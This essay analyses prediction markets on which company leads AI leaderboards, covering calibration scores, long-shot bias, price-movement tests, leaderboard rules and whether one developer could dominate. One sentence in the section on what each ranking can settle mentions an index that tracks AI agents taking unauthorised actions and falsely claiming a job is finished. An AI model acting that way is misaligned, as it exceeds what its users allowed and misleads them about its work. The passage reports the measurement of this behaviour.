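The table scores twelve prices from news reports and saved market pages. Each is the price of whichever company was leading at the time, so the choice of contract did not depend on the result.

| Date of price | Check | Leader and price | Leader won? | Brier score | Leader-stays score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jan 2025 | End of Jan 2025 | Google 83% | Probably | 0.029 | 0 |
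| Early Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | Google 36% | Yes | 0.410 | 0 |
| Late Aug 2025 | End of 2025 | Google 58% | Yes | 0.176 | 0 |
| Late Nov 2025 | End of 2025 | Google 91% | Yes | 0.008 | 0 |
| Late Dec 2025 | End of Mar 2026 | Google 74% | No | 0.548 | 1 |
| Late Dec 2025 | End of Jun 2026 | Google 65% | No | 0.423 | 1 |
| 12 Jan 2026 | End of Mar 2026 | Google 79% | No | 0.624 | 1 |
| 24 Mar 2026 | End of Mar 2026 | Anthropic 97% | Yes | 0.001 | 0 |
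| 24 Mar 2026 | End of Jun 2026 | Anthropic 57% | Yes | 0.187 | 0 |
| 15 Jun 2026 | End of Jun 2026 | Anthropic 90% | Yes | 0.010 | 0 |
| 13 Oct 2026 | End of Oct 2026 | Google 70% | Yes | 0.090 | 0 |
| 24 Nov 2026 | End of Nov 2026 | Google 97% | Almost certainly | 0.001 | 0 |

The average price was 75%, and the leader won nine times out of twelve, also 75%. The average Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for the leader-stays forecast. Calibrated prices at these levels would score 0.16 on average.

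These prices come from two platforms and are only the ones somebody happened to write down, often because they were striking, so this is not a calibration study. The five prices from the last month before a check scored an average of 0.026, which is excellent, although forecasting that the leader would stay the leader was right all five times. The seven earlier prices scored an average of 0.34, worse than a coin toss, but that average includes the three related failures.

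A single market can change the averages a lot. On 27 September 2026, when Anthropic led, Google's contract for October cost 8 cents. The table leaves this market out because Anthropic's price isn't available. Google won, so its contract alone scores 0.85. Adding that score raises the short-term average from 0.026 to 0.16, almost the same as the leader-stays forecast's average over those six cases (0.17).

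The named-model markets, where every listed contract can lose, would need a separate test.

### Why fifteen months is a small sample

Counting contracts makes the record look much longer than it is. Polymarket's market for February 2026 had 25 contracts, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February*. Anthropic's paid out and the other 24 didn't, but all 25 depended on the same line of one leaderboard.

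Those extra contracts also make the scores look better. The January forecast for March had a total squared error of 1.57, an average of 0.14 across its eleven contracts. If Polymarket had listed another fourteen companies with no chance, the average over 25 contracts would have been 0.063. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes a scale on which a score below 0.1 is "great", so the same failed forecast would have been rated "great" with the longer list.

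Accuracy percentages have a similar weakness. ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* reports data specialist Alex McCullough's figures of 94.1% accuracy four hours before a market closes and around 90% a month before. If accuracy means how often the side priced above 50% won, someone who predicted No on every company in the February market would have scored 96%.

Successive months aren't independent either. The fifteen monthly winners form only three runs, two by Google and one by Anthropic. A trader who expected Anthropic to stay ahead from March to September was therefore right seven times, but for more or less the same reason each time.

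Even fifteen independent months would not be enough to judge how well the prices match the results. If the favourite were always priced at 80% and the prices were calibrated, the share of months the favourite won would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 246 months, or more than twenty years.

### Evidence from other markets

Researchers have far more data on prediction markets in general. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted this equation to the prices and results for each subject and length of time before the result:

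log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and P is how often the event really happens. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than they should and long shots less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

| Subject (Kalshi) | 12–24 hours before | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
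|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Prices more than a month before the result were usually too close to 50%. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, found the same tendency in every subject, with an overall b of 1.11. The bias was larger when the result was further away.

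The six subjects Le compared don't include technology, and Le left out the miscellaneous group that contains Polymarket's technology launches, so using another subject's correction for AI would be a guess. If we ignore the constant *a*, Google's 79% in January 2026 would become 78% with the entertainment correction and 91% with the sports one. Most of the corrections would have raised Google's chance and made the forecast for March even less accurate. That one failure is a reason not to apply the pattern mechanically to AI, though it doesn't refute a pattern based on millions of trades.

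Le's results also show that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Politics had the best Brier score of the six subjects (0.119) despite having by far the worst calibration. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well enough to outweigh the error in the percentages.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events. The average error fell each day as closing approached, most steeply on the last day. Bias was largest in the fifth of contracts with the lowest volume, but it did not fall steadily across the other four-fifths as volume rose. The Brier scores in Marginal Revolution's post are more favourable to busy markets. Markets with over $1 million in volume scored 0.016 a day before the result and 0.026 twelve hours before. Scores should fall as the result approaches and prices become more accurate,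 so the two figures may come from different sets of markets.

Comparing prices with a rival forecast is more informative. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) did this for the 2024 US elections, partly with data supplied by Kalshi. In the presidential race, four markets without tight betting limits were more accurate than three forecasts based on polls, scoring between 0.166 and 0.185 against 0.241 to 0.252. But this was a single result, and traders had leaned towards the winner. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Kalshi's market, scoring 0.192 against 0.241. Those House contracts had been open for six days and had drawn under $250,000 in total. The year-end AI market is also thinly traded, so it is closer to the House markets than to the presidential one.

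The general studies are most useful for prices in a market's last few days, when errors were smallest on Kalshi and the leader of the AI ranking rarely changes. They give less reason to trust an AI price set months ahead, because an unannounced model can change the result.

### Are long shots too expensive?

Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made small profits. At low prices, a small error in probability can cause a large loss. For example, if a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of what they spend. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and concluded that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No.

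On Polymarket the answer depends on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades up to March 2026. They measured what a purchase below 10 cents would have returned if the buyer had held it to the end:

| How the average is taken | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
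| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% |

The first figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%. The last figure is positive because long shots did worst in events with many contracts, and each event counts only once in that average.

In the technology category, probably the closest to the AI markets, buyers of long shots lost an average of 20.7% when each contract counted equally, while buyers at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report an average that counts each technology event equally, which would matter here because a market like February's is one event but 25 contracts.

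A single upset can also outweigh many small losses. On 12 January, buying one Yes share in every company priced below 10 cents would have cost less than 20 cents in total at the displayed prices, and would have paid $1 when Anthropic won.

Some AI long shots do look too expensive, though. In Polymarket's by-date market for 2026, Google was at 77% on 16 May and has since reached first place. Eleven companies outside the main contenders, from ByteDance at 15% to Meituan at 7%, had prices that added up to 111%. Taken literally, this means traders expected about one of the eleven to lead at some point in 2026. By the end of November, none had finished a month in first place. Nobody had traded Alibaba's contract, which was at 9%, so some of those percentages were hardly forecasts.

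### How much a good forecast should move

A price can change a lot and still be a good forecast, because it should move when traders learn something new. But traders shouldn't be able to predict the direction. If everyone expected a contract at 50 cents to rise to 60, they would buy it now and push the price up. The average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probability, should therefore equal today's price.

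This limits how much a good price can move over its lifetime. Call the successive prices p₀, p₁ and so on up to p_T, which is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. For each step, the expected squared move is

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²]

When the steps are added together, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

E[sum of squared moves] = E[p_T²] − p₀²

Since p_T is either 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, and its average is the starting price. The expected total is therefore p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀), regardless of how often news arrives or how important each piece is.

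*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the rule with a bet that two coin tosses will both be heads. The chance starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin is tails and the chance falls to zero, a squared move of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and the squared moves add up to 5/16. The average of the two totals is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

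The table applies the rule to four AI contracts, using the few prices available for each.

| Contract | Prices | Sum of squared moves | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2025 | 36% → 58% → 91% → 100% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Google, March 2026 | 74% → 79% → 1.3% → 0% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 57% → 90% → 96% → 100% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Google, October 2026 | 8% → 70% → 100% | 0.47 | 0.07 |

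The squared moves in Google's October price added up to more than six times the expected total. But the expected total is an average, and a long shot that wins will usually far exceed it. Since squared moves can't be negative, the chance of a total at least k times the expected one is at most 1/k, or about 16% for October. That limit is too high to call the movement irrational, especially in a contract chosen because its price had moved so much.

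Price reversals become suspicious when they keep happening without making traders more certain of the result. If a contract rises from 50% to 70% and falls back to 50%, the round trip adds 0.08 to the sum of its squared price changes, but traders are as uncertain as before. For a contract that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that this sum would exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time if prices were rational, and they think the true threshold is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 14 such round trips, followed by a jump from 50% to the final result, which is far more movement than two changes of favourite in a year.

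Testing several contracts together is stronger than testing one, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the standard version of their test unless the squared price moves add up to at least 3. For the four AI contracts, they add up to 1.36.

A proper test would also need midpoint prices at regular intervals. If trades in a quiet market alternate between a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, each switch adds 0.0036 (0.06 squared) to the contract's total movement, even if nobody has changed their mind. After 70 switches the total is about 0.25, which is the most that any contract should move on average.

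### Too much movement early, too little late

Tests on larger datasets give mixed results. Augenblick and Rabin found that more than 3,000 forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events changed their minds about 20% more than they should have. After filtering out trading noise, Augenblick and Rabin also found that prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount overall.

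That average seems to combine two opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) divided more than 20,000 games on Betfair into periods. Prices moved too much early on, when each event was weak evidence of the final score, and too little near the end, when events were more decisive. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern, moving too much until about two weeks before the options expired. In a laboratory experiment, people treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, and gave strong evidence too little weight.

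There is also evidence that Kalshi prices react slowly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared live basketball prices with a win probability calculated from the state of the game. Prices were well calibrated before games began. During play, when the calculated probability changed by 10 percentage points within a minute, the price moved only about 6.4 percentage points in that minute.

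If AI traders behave the same way, year-end prices should react too much to vague news in spring and too little to a strong Arena score close to the check. There are possible examples of both. Google announced new chips in April 2026, and *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape* (Miller, 2026) credited the announcement with lifting Google's chance of leading in June to 31.5%. New chips are very weak evidence of how Arena users will vote two months later. In mid-October, Google's price was only 70% even though Argon was already in first place, which could have been a slow reaction or sensible caution about rival releases.

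The year-end 2026 market doesn't fit the pattern so far. Before a contract settles, its squared price moves should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p), where p is the price. Google's price on Kalshi fell from 51% in January to 48%, 26% and then 19% in May. The squared moves add up to 0.054, while p(1 − p) fell by 0.096. The price moved less than expected because it kept falling instead of swinging back and forth.

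## How the answer changes with the leaderboard

Prices can also be wrong because traders read the wrong table. This seems to have happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Arena added it to the text ranking the same day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 with high reasoning ranked first in every Arena category. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* also reported that it was first for text. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) reports that OpenAI's price to win the month reached 73% on Polymarket.

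One account in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* held about 1,342 Yes shares at 52 cents each, or roughly $700 in total. Google won, so the shares became worthless.

### GPT-5 and the wrong table

Polymarket's contract used Arena's table without style control, where Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the month first. GPT-5 was first on Arena's default table, which almost certainly applied style control.

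Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed that people were misreading the site. Raab reported that McCoy put $4,500 on Gemini in Kalshi's monthly market and made $10,000 within a few hours. If the $10,000 was all profit, he ended up with 3.2 times his stake. Since a contract can't be worth more than $1, he would have paid an average of 31 cents or less per contract on a company that went on to win.

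Raab doesn't say what people had misread, but it was most likely style control. New votes rarely change the order of a ranking within a few hours, but traders can check a rule in minutes.

The mistake looked smaller on Kalshi, where GPT-5 High peaked at 32%. But Kalshi's contract covered only that model, while Polymarket's covered every OpenAI model. Arena added three more versions of GPT-5 on 15 August.

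Another Kalshi user saw a tie on the leaderboard that month and couldn't understand why the prices were so far apart, PYMNTS reported. The user thought GPT was a bargain because the order might flip. But a tie in rank didn't mean equal chances of winning, since Kalshi's monthly market broke ties by score and its year-end market counted a tie as a loss for every company in it. By 28 August, PYMNTS found Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-5.

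The default table changed too. In October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,451 points, followed by two Claude models with 1,446 and 1,445. GPT-5 had dropped out of the top five and was below two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 Preview from February and a version of GPT-4o from March.

### Who led elsewhere in August 2025

Most other rankings favoured GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models on it at release, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, which also compares it with its rivals on individual tests:

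| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 145 | 147 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 22% | 0% | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME (school competition mathematics) | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 66% | 41% | 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 10% | 5% | 16% |

Gemini, the model that won the market, was last or joint last in every row. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on both sets of puzzles. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* reported that GPT-5's high, medium and low settings took the top three places on LiveBench, but that GPT-5 came only fifth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems.

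GPT-5's rank also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do. According to Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at its high setting but below GPT-4.1, an older model, at its minimal setting (quoted in Willison, 2025). A contract on "GPT-5" would therefore have to specify the setting as well as the leaderboard.

### Polymarket's paired markets

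Polymarket later ran two company markets at the same time, one based on the table without style control and one on the default table. Both markets paid out on the same company in each of the four months for which both results are known. The default-table results come from two Accrue pages on November and December, and from Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* and *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?*.

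| Month | Winner, style control off | Winner, style control on | Volume, off | Volume, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google | Google | $7.5m | $0.9m |
| December 2025 | Google | Google | $36.3m | $2.4m |
| January 2026 | Google | Google | $29.0m | $1.1m |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | $22.5m | $0.9m |

A paired market also ran in October 2025. Its OpenAI contract had fallen to 0.1 cents in the last trades Struct recorded, and the default table had Google first that month, so October probably matched as well.

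Four matches are reassuring but don't prove much. If the two tables disagreed in half of all months, four matches in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Google also won three of the four with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's launch would have been a better test, but the confirmed pairs begin only in November.

The setting matters more for markets on named models than for markets on companies. On 31 August 2026, the two tables had different Claude models in first place, so two markets using different tables would have resolved to the same company but to different models.

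In late November 2026 Google's Carbon was first on both tables, 11 points ahead of Argon without style control and 7 ahead with it.

### Who led in November 2026

Google's lead was limited to text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's rankings for web development and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Fable 5.2 also ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, with 65 points at the model's highest setting.

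On ARC-AGI-3, a newer reasoning test in the ARC series, the ranking depends on the test setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which makes the test, says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup but 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

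The table below adds LiveBench's coding scores from August. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The standard ARC-AGI-3 row compares only two models.

| Ranking | Model in front | Score | Best rival company | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, style control off, 24 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,539 | 1,523 at most | At least 16 |
| Arena text, style control on, 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 | 1,511 (Meta) | 16 |
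| Arena web development, late November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | – | – |
| Arena agents, late November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis index, November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup, November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | 70.3% (OpenAI) | 8.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI, November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | – | – |
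| LiveBench coding, late August | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 85.99 | 83.94 (OpenAI) | 2.05 |

The leads can't be compared across rows because the points measure different things. A 16-point lead on Arena means the leader should win about 52% of direct votes, while an 8.7-point lead on ARC-AGI-3 is a difference in test scores.

Someone who bought Google in November because it had "the best AI" picked the winning contract, though arguably for the wrong reason. Anthropic had the stronger claim for agents and web development, work that many companies pay for. Knowing this wouldn't have helped a trader. DeFi Rate warned readers that they can't tell how the text market will settle from a screenshot of a coding or agent ranking.

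The agent ranking also depends on what Arena chooses to count. It uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether people download the files, express disapproval or ask for another try. In the autumn of 2026 Arena changed two of these signals because they had penalised models for being good:

- Steerability used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user's correction. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.
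- Another signal measured how many turns a model needed to recover from a failed command. A model whose commands never failed got no credit. Since 12 October, Arena has counted failures per command, and an AI judge decides which failures were the model's fault.

Arena said the second change moved many models' scores. The favourite in a market on the agent ranking could therefore shift when a definition changes, even if no company releases a new model.

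### Kalshi's market on the best coding model

Kalshi has a year-end market on a different leaderboard, LiveBench. It pays out on the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. The average combines scores for writing code and for completing code that someone else has started. LiveBench rewrites its questions from time to time so that models can't memorise the answers.

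In 商傳媒's account of the race in late August, Claude Fable 5 was first with a score of 85.99, but OpenAI had four of the top six places. OpenAI's best models were GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, GPT-5.2 Codex with 83.62 and GPT-5.6 Luna with 82.91. Google's best model was sixteenth, with 78.89.

Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, but a panel of eight gave it a median forecast of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset would come from a Codex version of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not yet released one. This is plausible, since the older GPT-5.2 Codex scored within a third of a point of GPT-5.6 Sol.

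If the panel was right, anyone who bought Anthropic at 60 cents overpaid by 25 cents. But it's unclear whether the eight panellists were people or AI models. 商傳媒 calls them experts from different fields, without naming them or explaining how they made their forecasts. It also calls the group an "AI panel", and nine days earlier it had published a story about three AI models' forecasts for the Japanese stock market. Until someone identifies the panellists, their forecast deserves little weight as expert opinion.

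A simple base rate is closer to the traders' price of 60 cents. On Arena's text ranking, the company that won one month also won four months later in six of eleven cases, or 55%. LiveBench is a different test and its leaders may change faster, but the comparison gives no reason to think the price was absurd.

An earlier, undated listing in Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* had Anthropic at 59%, OpenAI at 28% and Google at 13%. Those prices add up to 100%, which implies no chance that a company without a contract will finish first. The panel put that chance at 9.5%. In August, Abacus.AI, which had no Kalshi contract, was fifth on LiveBench with a model it had built from the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3. If an unlisted company finishes first, all nine contracts pay nothing.

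### Does first place mean the most capable model?

Arena scores have clearly risen with capability over several years, but it is less clear that they rank the best few models correctly.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test. Its thinking version won Kalshi's monthly market from March to June 2026, although Anthropic released three newer models during that run. Epoch AI gives all three a higher score:

| Model | Joined Arena's text ranking | Epoch index | Confidence interval |
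|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 April 2026 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 June 2026 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

At the end of June, the model with the lowest Epoch score of the four was first on Arena. Fable 5 has the highest score but is the weakest evidence, because Anthropic had to suspend it two days after it joined the ranking. Opus 4.7 had more than ten weeks to overtake its predecessor but did not. Opus 4.7 had also put Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index in April, with 57 points.

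The Epoch scores don't prove that Arena had the wrong order. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily, particularly for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are less than a point apart. Epoch also lists these models at their maximum effort, while Arena's users may see a version that spends less time on each answer. Still, the newer models score higher on a broad set of tests, and it would be odd if Anthropic had released three successors that were no better.

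A more likely explanation is that most people's questions are no longer hard for these models. When both answers are correct, voters choose the one they find clearer or more pleasant, and an older model can keep winning those votes for a long time. Opus 4.6 was still second on the default table in the week of 31 August, almost seven months after its release.

Traders did not need to work out which Claude model was most capable. DeFi Rate credited the launch of Opus 4.7 with raising Anthropic's April price on Polymarket to 93.5%, but the same page lists Anthropic at 95% before the launch. The launch probably added little, since Anthropic's older model was already enough to win.

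OpenAI was a more extreme case in October 2026. On 13 October, 吳 reported that Polymarket traders gave it less than a 1% chance of winning the month. A week earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). Anyone who used the price to measure research ability would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was barely competitive.

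The price was still a good forecast. Google won the October market, and mid-month OpenAI had no model in the top four on Arena's default table.

A model's skill at mathematical research has very little effect on its text ranking. Few visitors to Arena post open problems, and fewer still could tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one. Arena has a separate ranking for its most demanding questions, but only 5.5% of prompts qualified when it introduced the category in November 2025. Its mathematics category also depends on which answers users prefer.

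These two cases make it hard to defend "best AI model" as a description of what the monthly markets measure. An accurate description would be "most preferred chatbot on Arena."

### The case for using Arena

Arena's first advantage over a fixed test is that people bring their own questions. Contrary Research counted over 3.5 million votes by September 2025, and the total had reached 9.24 million by late November 2026, an increase of about 400,000 a month. No exam writer could invent that many questions, and companies can't train their models to memorise answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

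Fixed tests also stop distinguishing between models once several of them score close to 100%. When GPT-5 came out, it scored 66% on ARC-AGI-1, 10% on ARC-AGI-2 and 22% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. The best scores have since reached 99%, 96% and 100%, according to Epoch AI. Arena scores have no maximum, because a better model can always win more votes against the previous leader.

New models usually appear on Arena quickly. GPT-5 appeared on the day of its release, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 appeared a day after theirs, and Opus 4.8 took nine days. Speed matters for a monthly contract, which would be unfair if half the eligible models had not yet been tested.

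Finally, anyone can open the Arena leaderboard at noon on the last day of the month and see which company won. A contract on "the most capable model" would need a judge, and traders who lost money would dispute the judge's opinion. Arena's known weaknesses, such as private testing and sensitivity to a few votes, make its ranking a less reliable measure of model quality, but they rarely leave doubt about which company won.

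LiveBench has this last advantage too, and its answers are objectively right or wrong. Kalshi's coding market shows that a platform can build a contract on a test of ability. But LiveBench's coding average covers only two kinds of task, so it would be a worse guide to how a model handles everything else people ask.

### What each ranking can settle

Arena's text ranking shows which company's model its users prefer in conversation when they don't know who made it, but not whether the model's answers are true. The web development ranking is closer to practical work because users compare pages and applications that the models have built, but a page can look good and still have bad code.

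The agent ranking is Arena's best list for judging whether a model finishes real tasks, provided the reader accepts the signals Arena has chosen. Since October 2026 Arena has also published an Alignment Index, which tracks failures in agent sessions, such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a job is finished. A hospital or a bank might reasonably call the model that leads the index the best, even if another company leads the text ranking.

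Composite indices like those of Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are the better guide to general ability, but a small lead on them doesn't show which model is better. In mid-2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 161.0, with uncertainty intervals more than ten points wide. The two companies were effectively tied on Epoch's index, while Anthropic was Arena's monthly winner throughout the summer.

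A ranking can also leave out a model that is already on sale. Arena's changelog records GPT-5.5 High and GPT-5.5 Instant joining the text ranking, but not GPT-5.5 Pro, which was level with Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Its absence may have made OpenAI look weaker than it was, although nobody knows how Arena's users would have voted on it.

No public ranking covers the models that companies keep to themselves. A developer can submit a model to Arena before releasing it, as Google did with Carbon, but it can also keep its strongest system in-house for months of research. Epoch's list includes one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but it is marked "Unreleased" and its score column is empty.

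## What changes of leader say about lasting dominance by one developer

Some forecasters expect one AI developer to achieve lasting dominance, meaning a lead so large and durable that rivals can't close it. First place in the monthly results went from Google to Anthropic and back within fifteen months. This is some evidence that nobody will pull away for good, but it is weaker than a simple extrapolation suggests. The monthly results also provide little evidence about the main reason people expect dominance, which is that AI may soon do most of the work of AI research.

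### Extrapolating the monthly results

If the chance of a change of leader stays at the estimated one in seven a month, and each month is independent of the others, the probability that today's leader stays first for another n months is (6/7)ⁿ. That is about 16% for one year and 0.4% for three years.

The three-year figure is less decisive than it looks because it depends on a rate estimated from only two changes of winner. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 1.8% to 42.8% a month. The leader would have a 52% chance of an unbroken three-year lead at the low end and almost no chance at the high end.

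Using a single best estimate also makes long leads look too unlikely. If the true rate is well below one in seven, a three-year lead becomes many times more likely, while a higher rate can only lower the chance from 0.4% to zero. Averaging over the possible rates allows for this. Suppose every monthly rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely before August 2025. After two changes in fourteen steps, the average chance of n more months without a change is

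(13 × 14 × 15) / ((n + 13)(n + 14)(n + 15))

| Unbroken lead from now | At one in seven a month | Across the 95% interval | Averaged over possible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16% | 0.1% to 80% | 16% |
| 24 months | 2.5% | Almost 0 to 65% | 5.0% |
| 36 months | 0.4% | Almost 0 to 52% | 2.2% |

For three years, the average is more than five times the simple estimate. Both cover only a run by today's leader that starts now, while a forecast that some developer will eventually dominate also covers runs by future leaders. Even at a constant one in seven, there is about a 5% chance that some company will have an unbroken three-year run within the next ten years.

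The calculation's weakest assumption is that changes of leader occur at a constant rate. Fifteen months of results can't contain a three-year lead, so the calculation has to assume that a company that has led for two years is as easy to overtake as one that took first place last month. People who expect dominance reject this assumption because they think a lead helps a company extend its lead. The calculation also equates first place with dominance, although a company could be first for years by a point or two.

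### How long leads last

Epoch AI's capabilities index covers a longer period than the monthly markets. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, stayed first for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes these shorter leads as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

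That is true of models but less clearly true of companies, because a company often replaces its own leading model. Putting together successive models from the same developer gives much longer leads. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had at least three long ones:

| OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index | Leading models | Length |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 days |
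| June to November 2025 | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 161 days |
| December 2025 to at least mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | At least 187 days |

OpenAI was therefore first on Epoch AI's index for more than 80% of the time between September 2024 and mid-June 2026. Yet it won none of the monthly markets from August 2025 onwards. Someone extrapolating from the index would expect a much more stable lead than someone extrapolating from the markets, and would expect a different company to hold it.

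Few people would say that OpenAI dominated AI in those months, though. Its GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and scored only 0.3 points more. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In a later version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so first place can change without a new release. It counts a change of leader however small the difference in score, and says some leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

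### How close the leaders are

The size of the lead is better evidence against dominance than the number of changes of leader. On Arena's default table, OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's in early 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the previous year's edition, the top four models were spread over about 97 points. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On Arena's scale, a 205-point lead meant that OpenAI's model would win about 77% of direct votes against Google's, while a 22-point lead meant that the top model would win 53% against the fourth-placed company's.

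Meta shows how fast a company can catch up. In March 2026 its best score was 1,335, which was 168 points behind Anthropic's. Stanford HAI described its performance as flat since early 2025. By late November Meta had the second-best score of any company, 16 points behind Google. It had rebuilt its AI team in the summer of 2025, partly by hiring researchers from rivals. Such researchers bring their knowledge of training methods with them.

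Developers without the most computing power haven't fallen far behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A lead of a few months is useful for winning customers or a monthly bet, but it is far from insurmountable.

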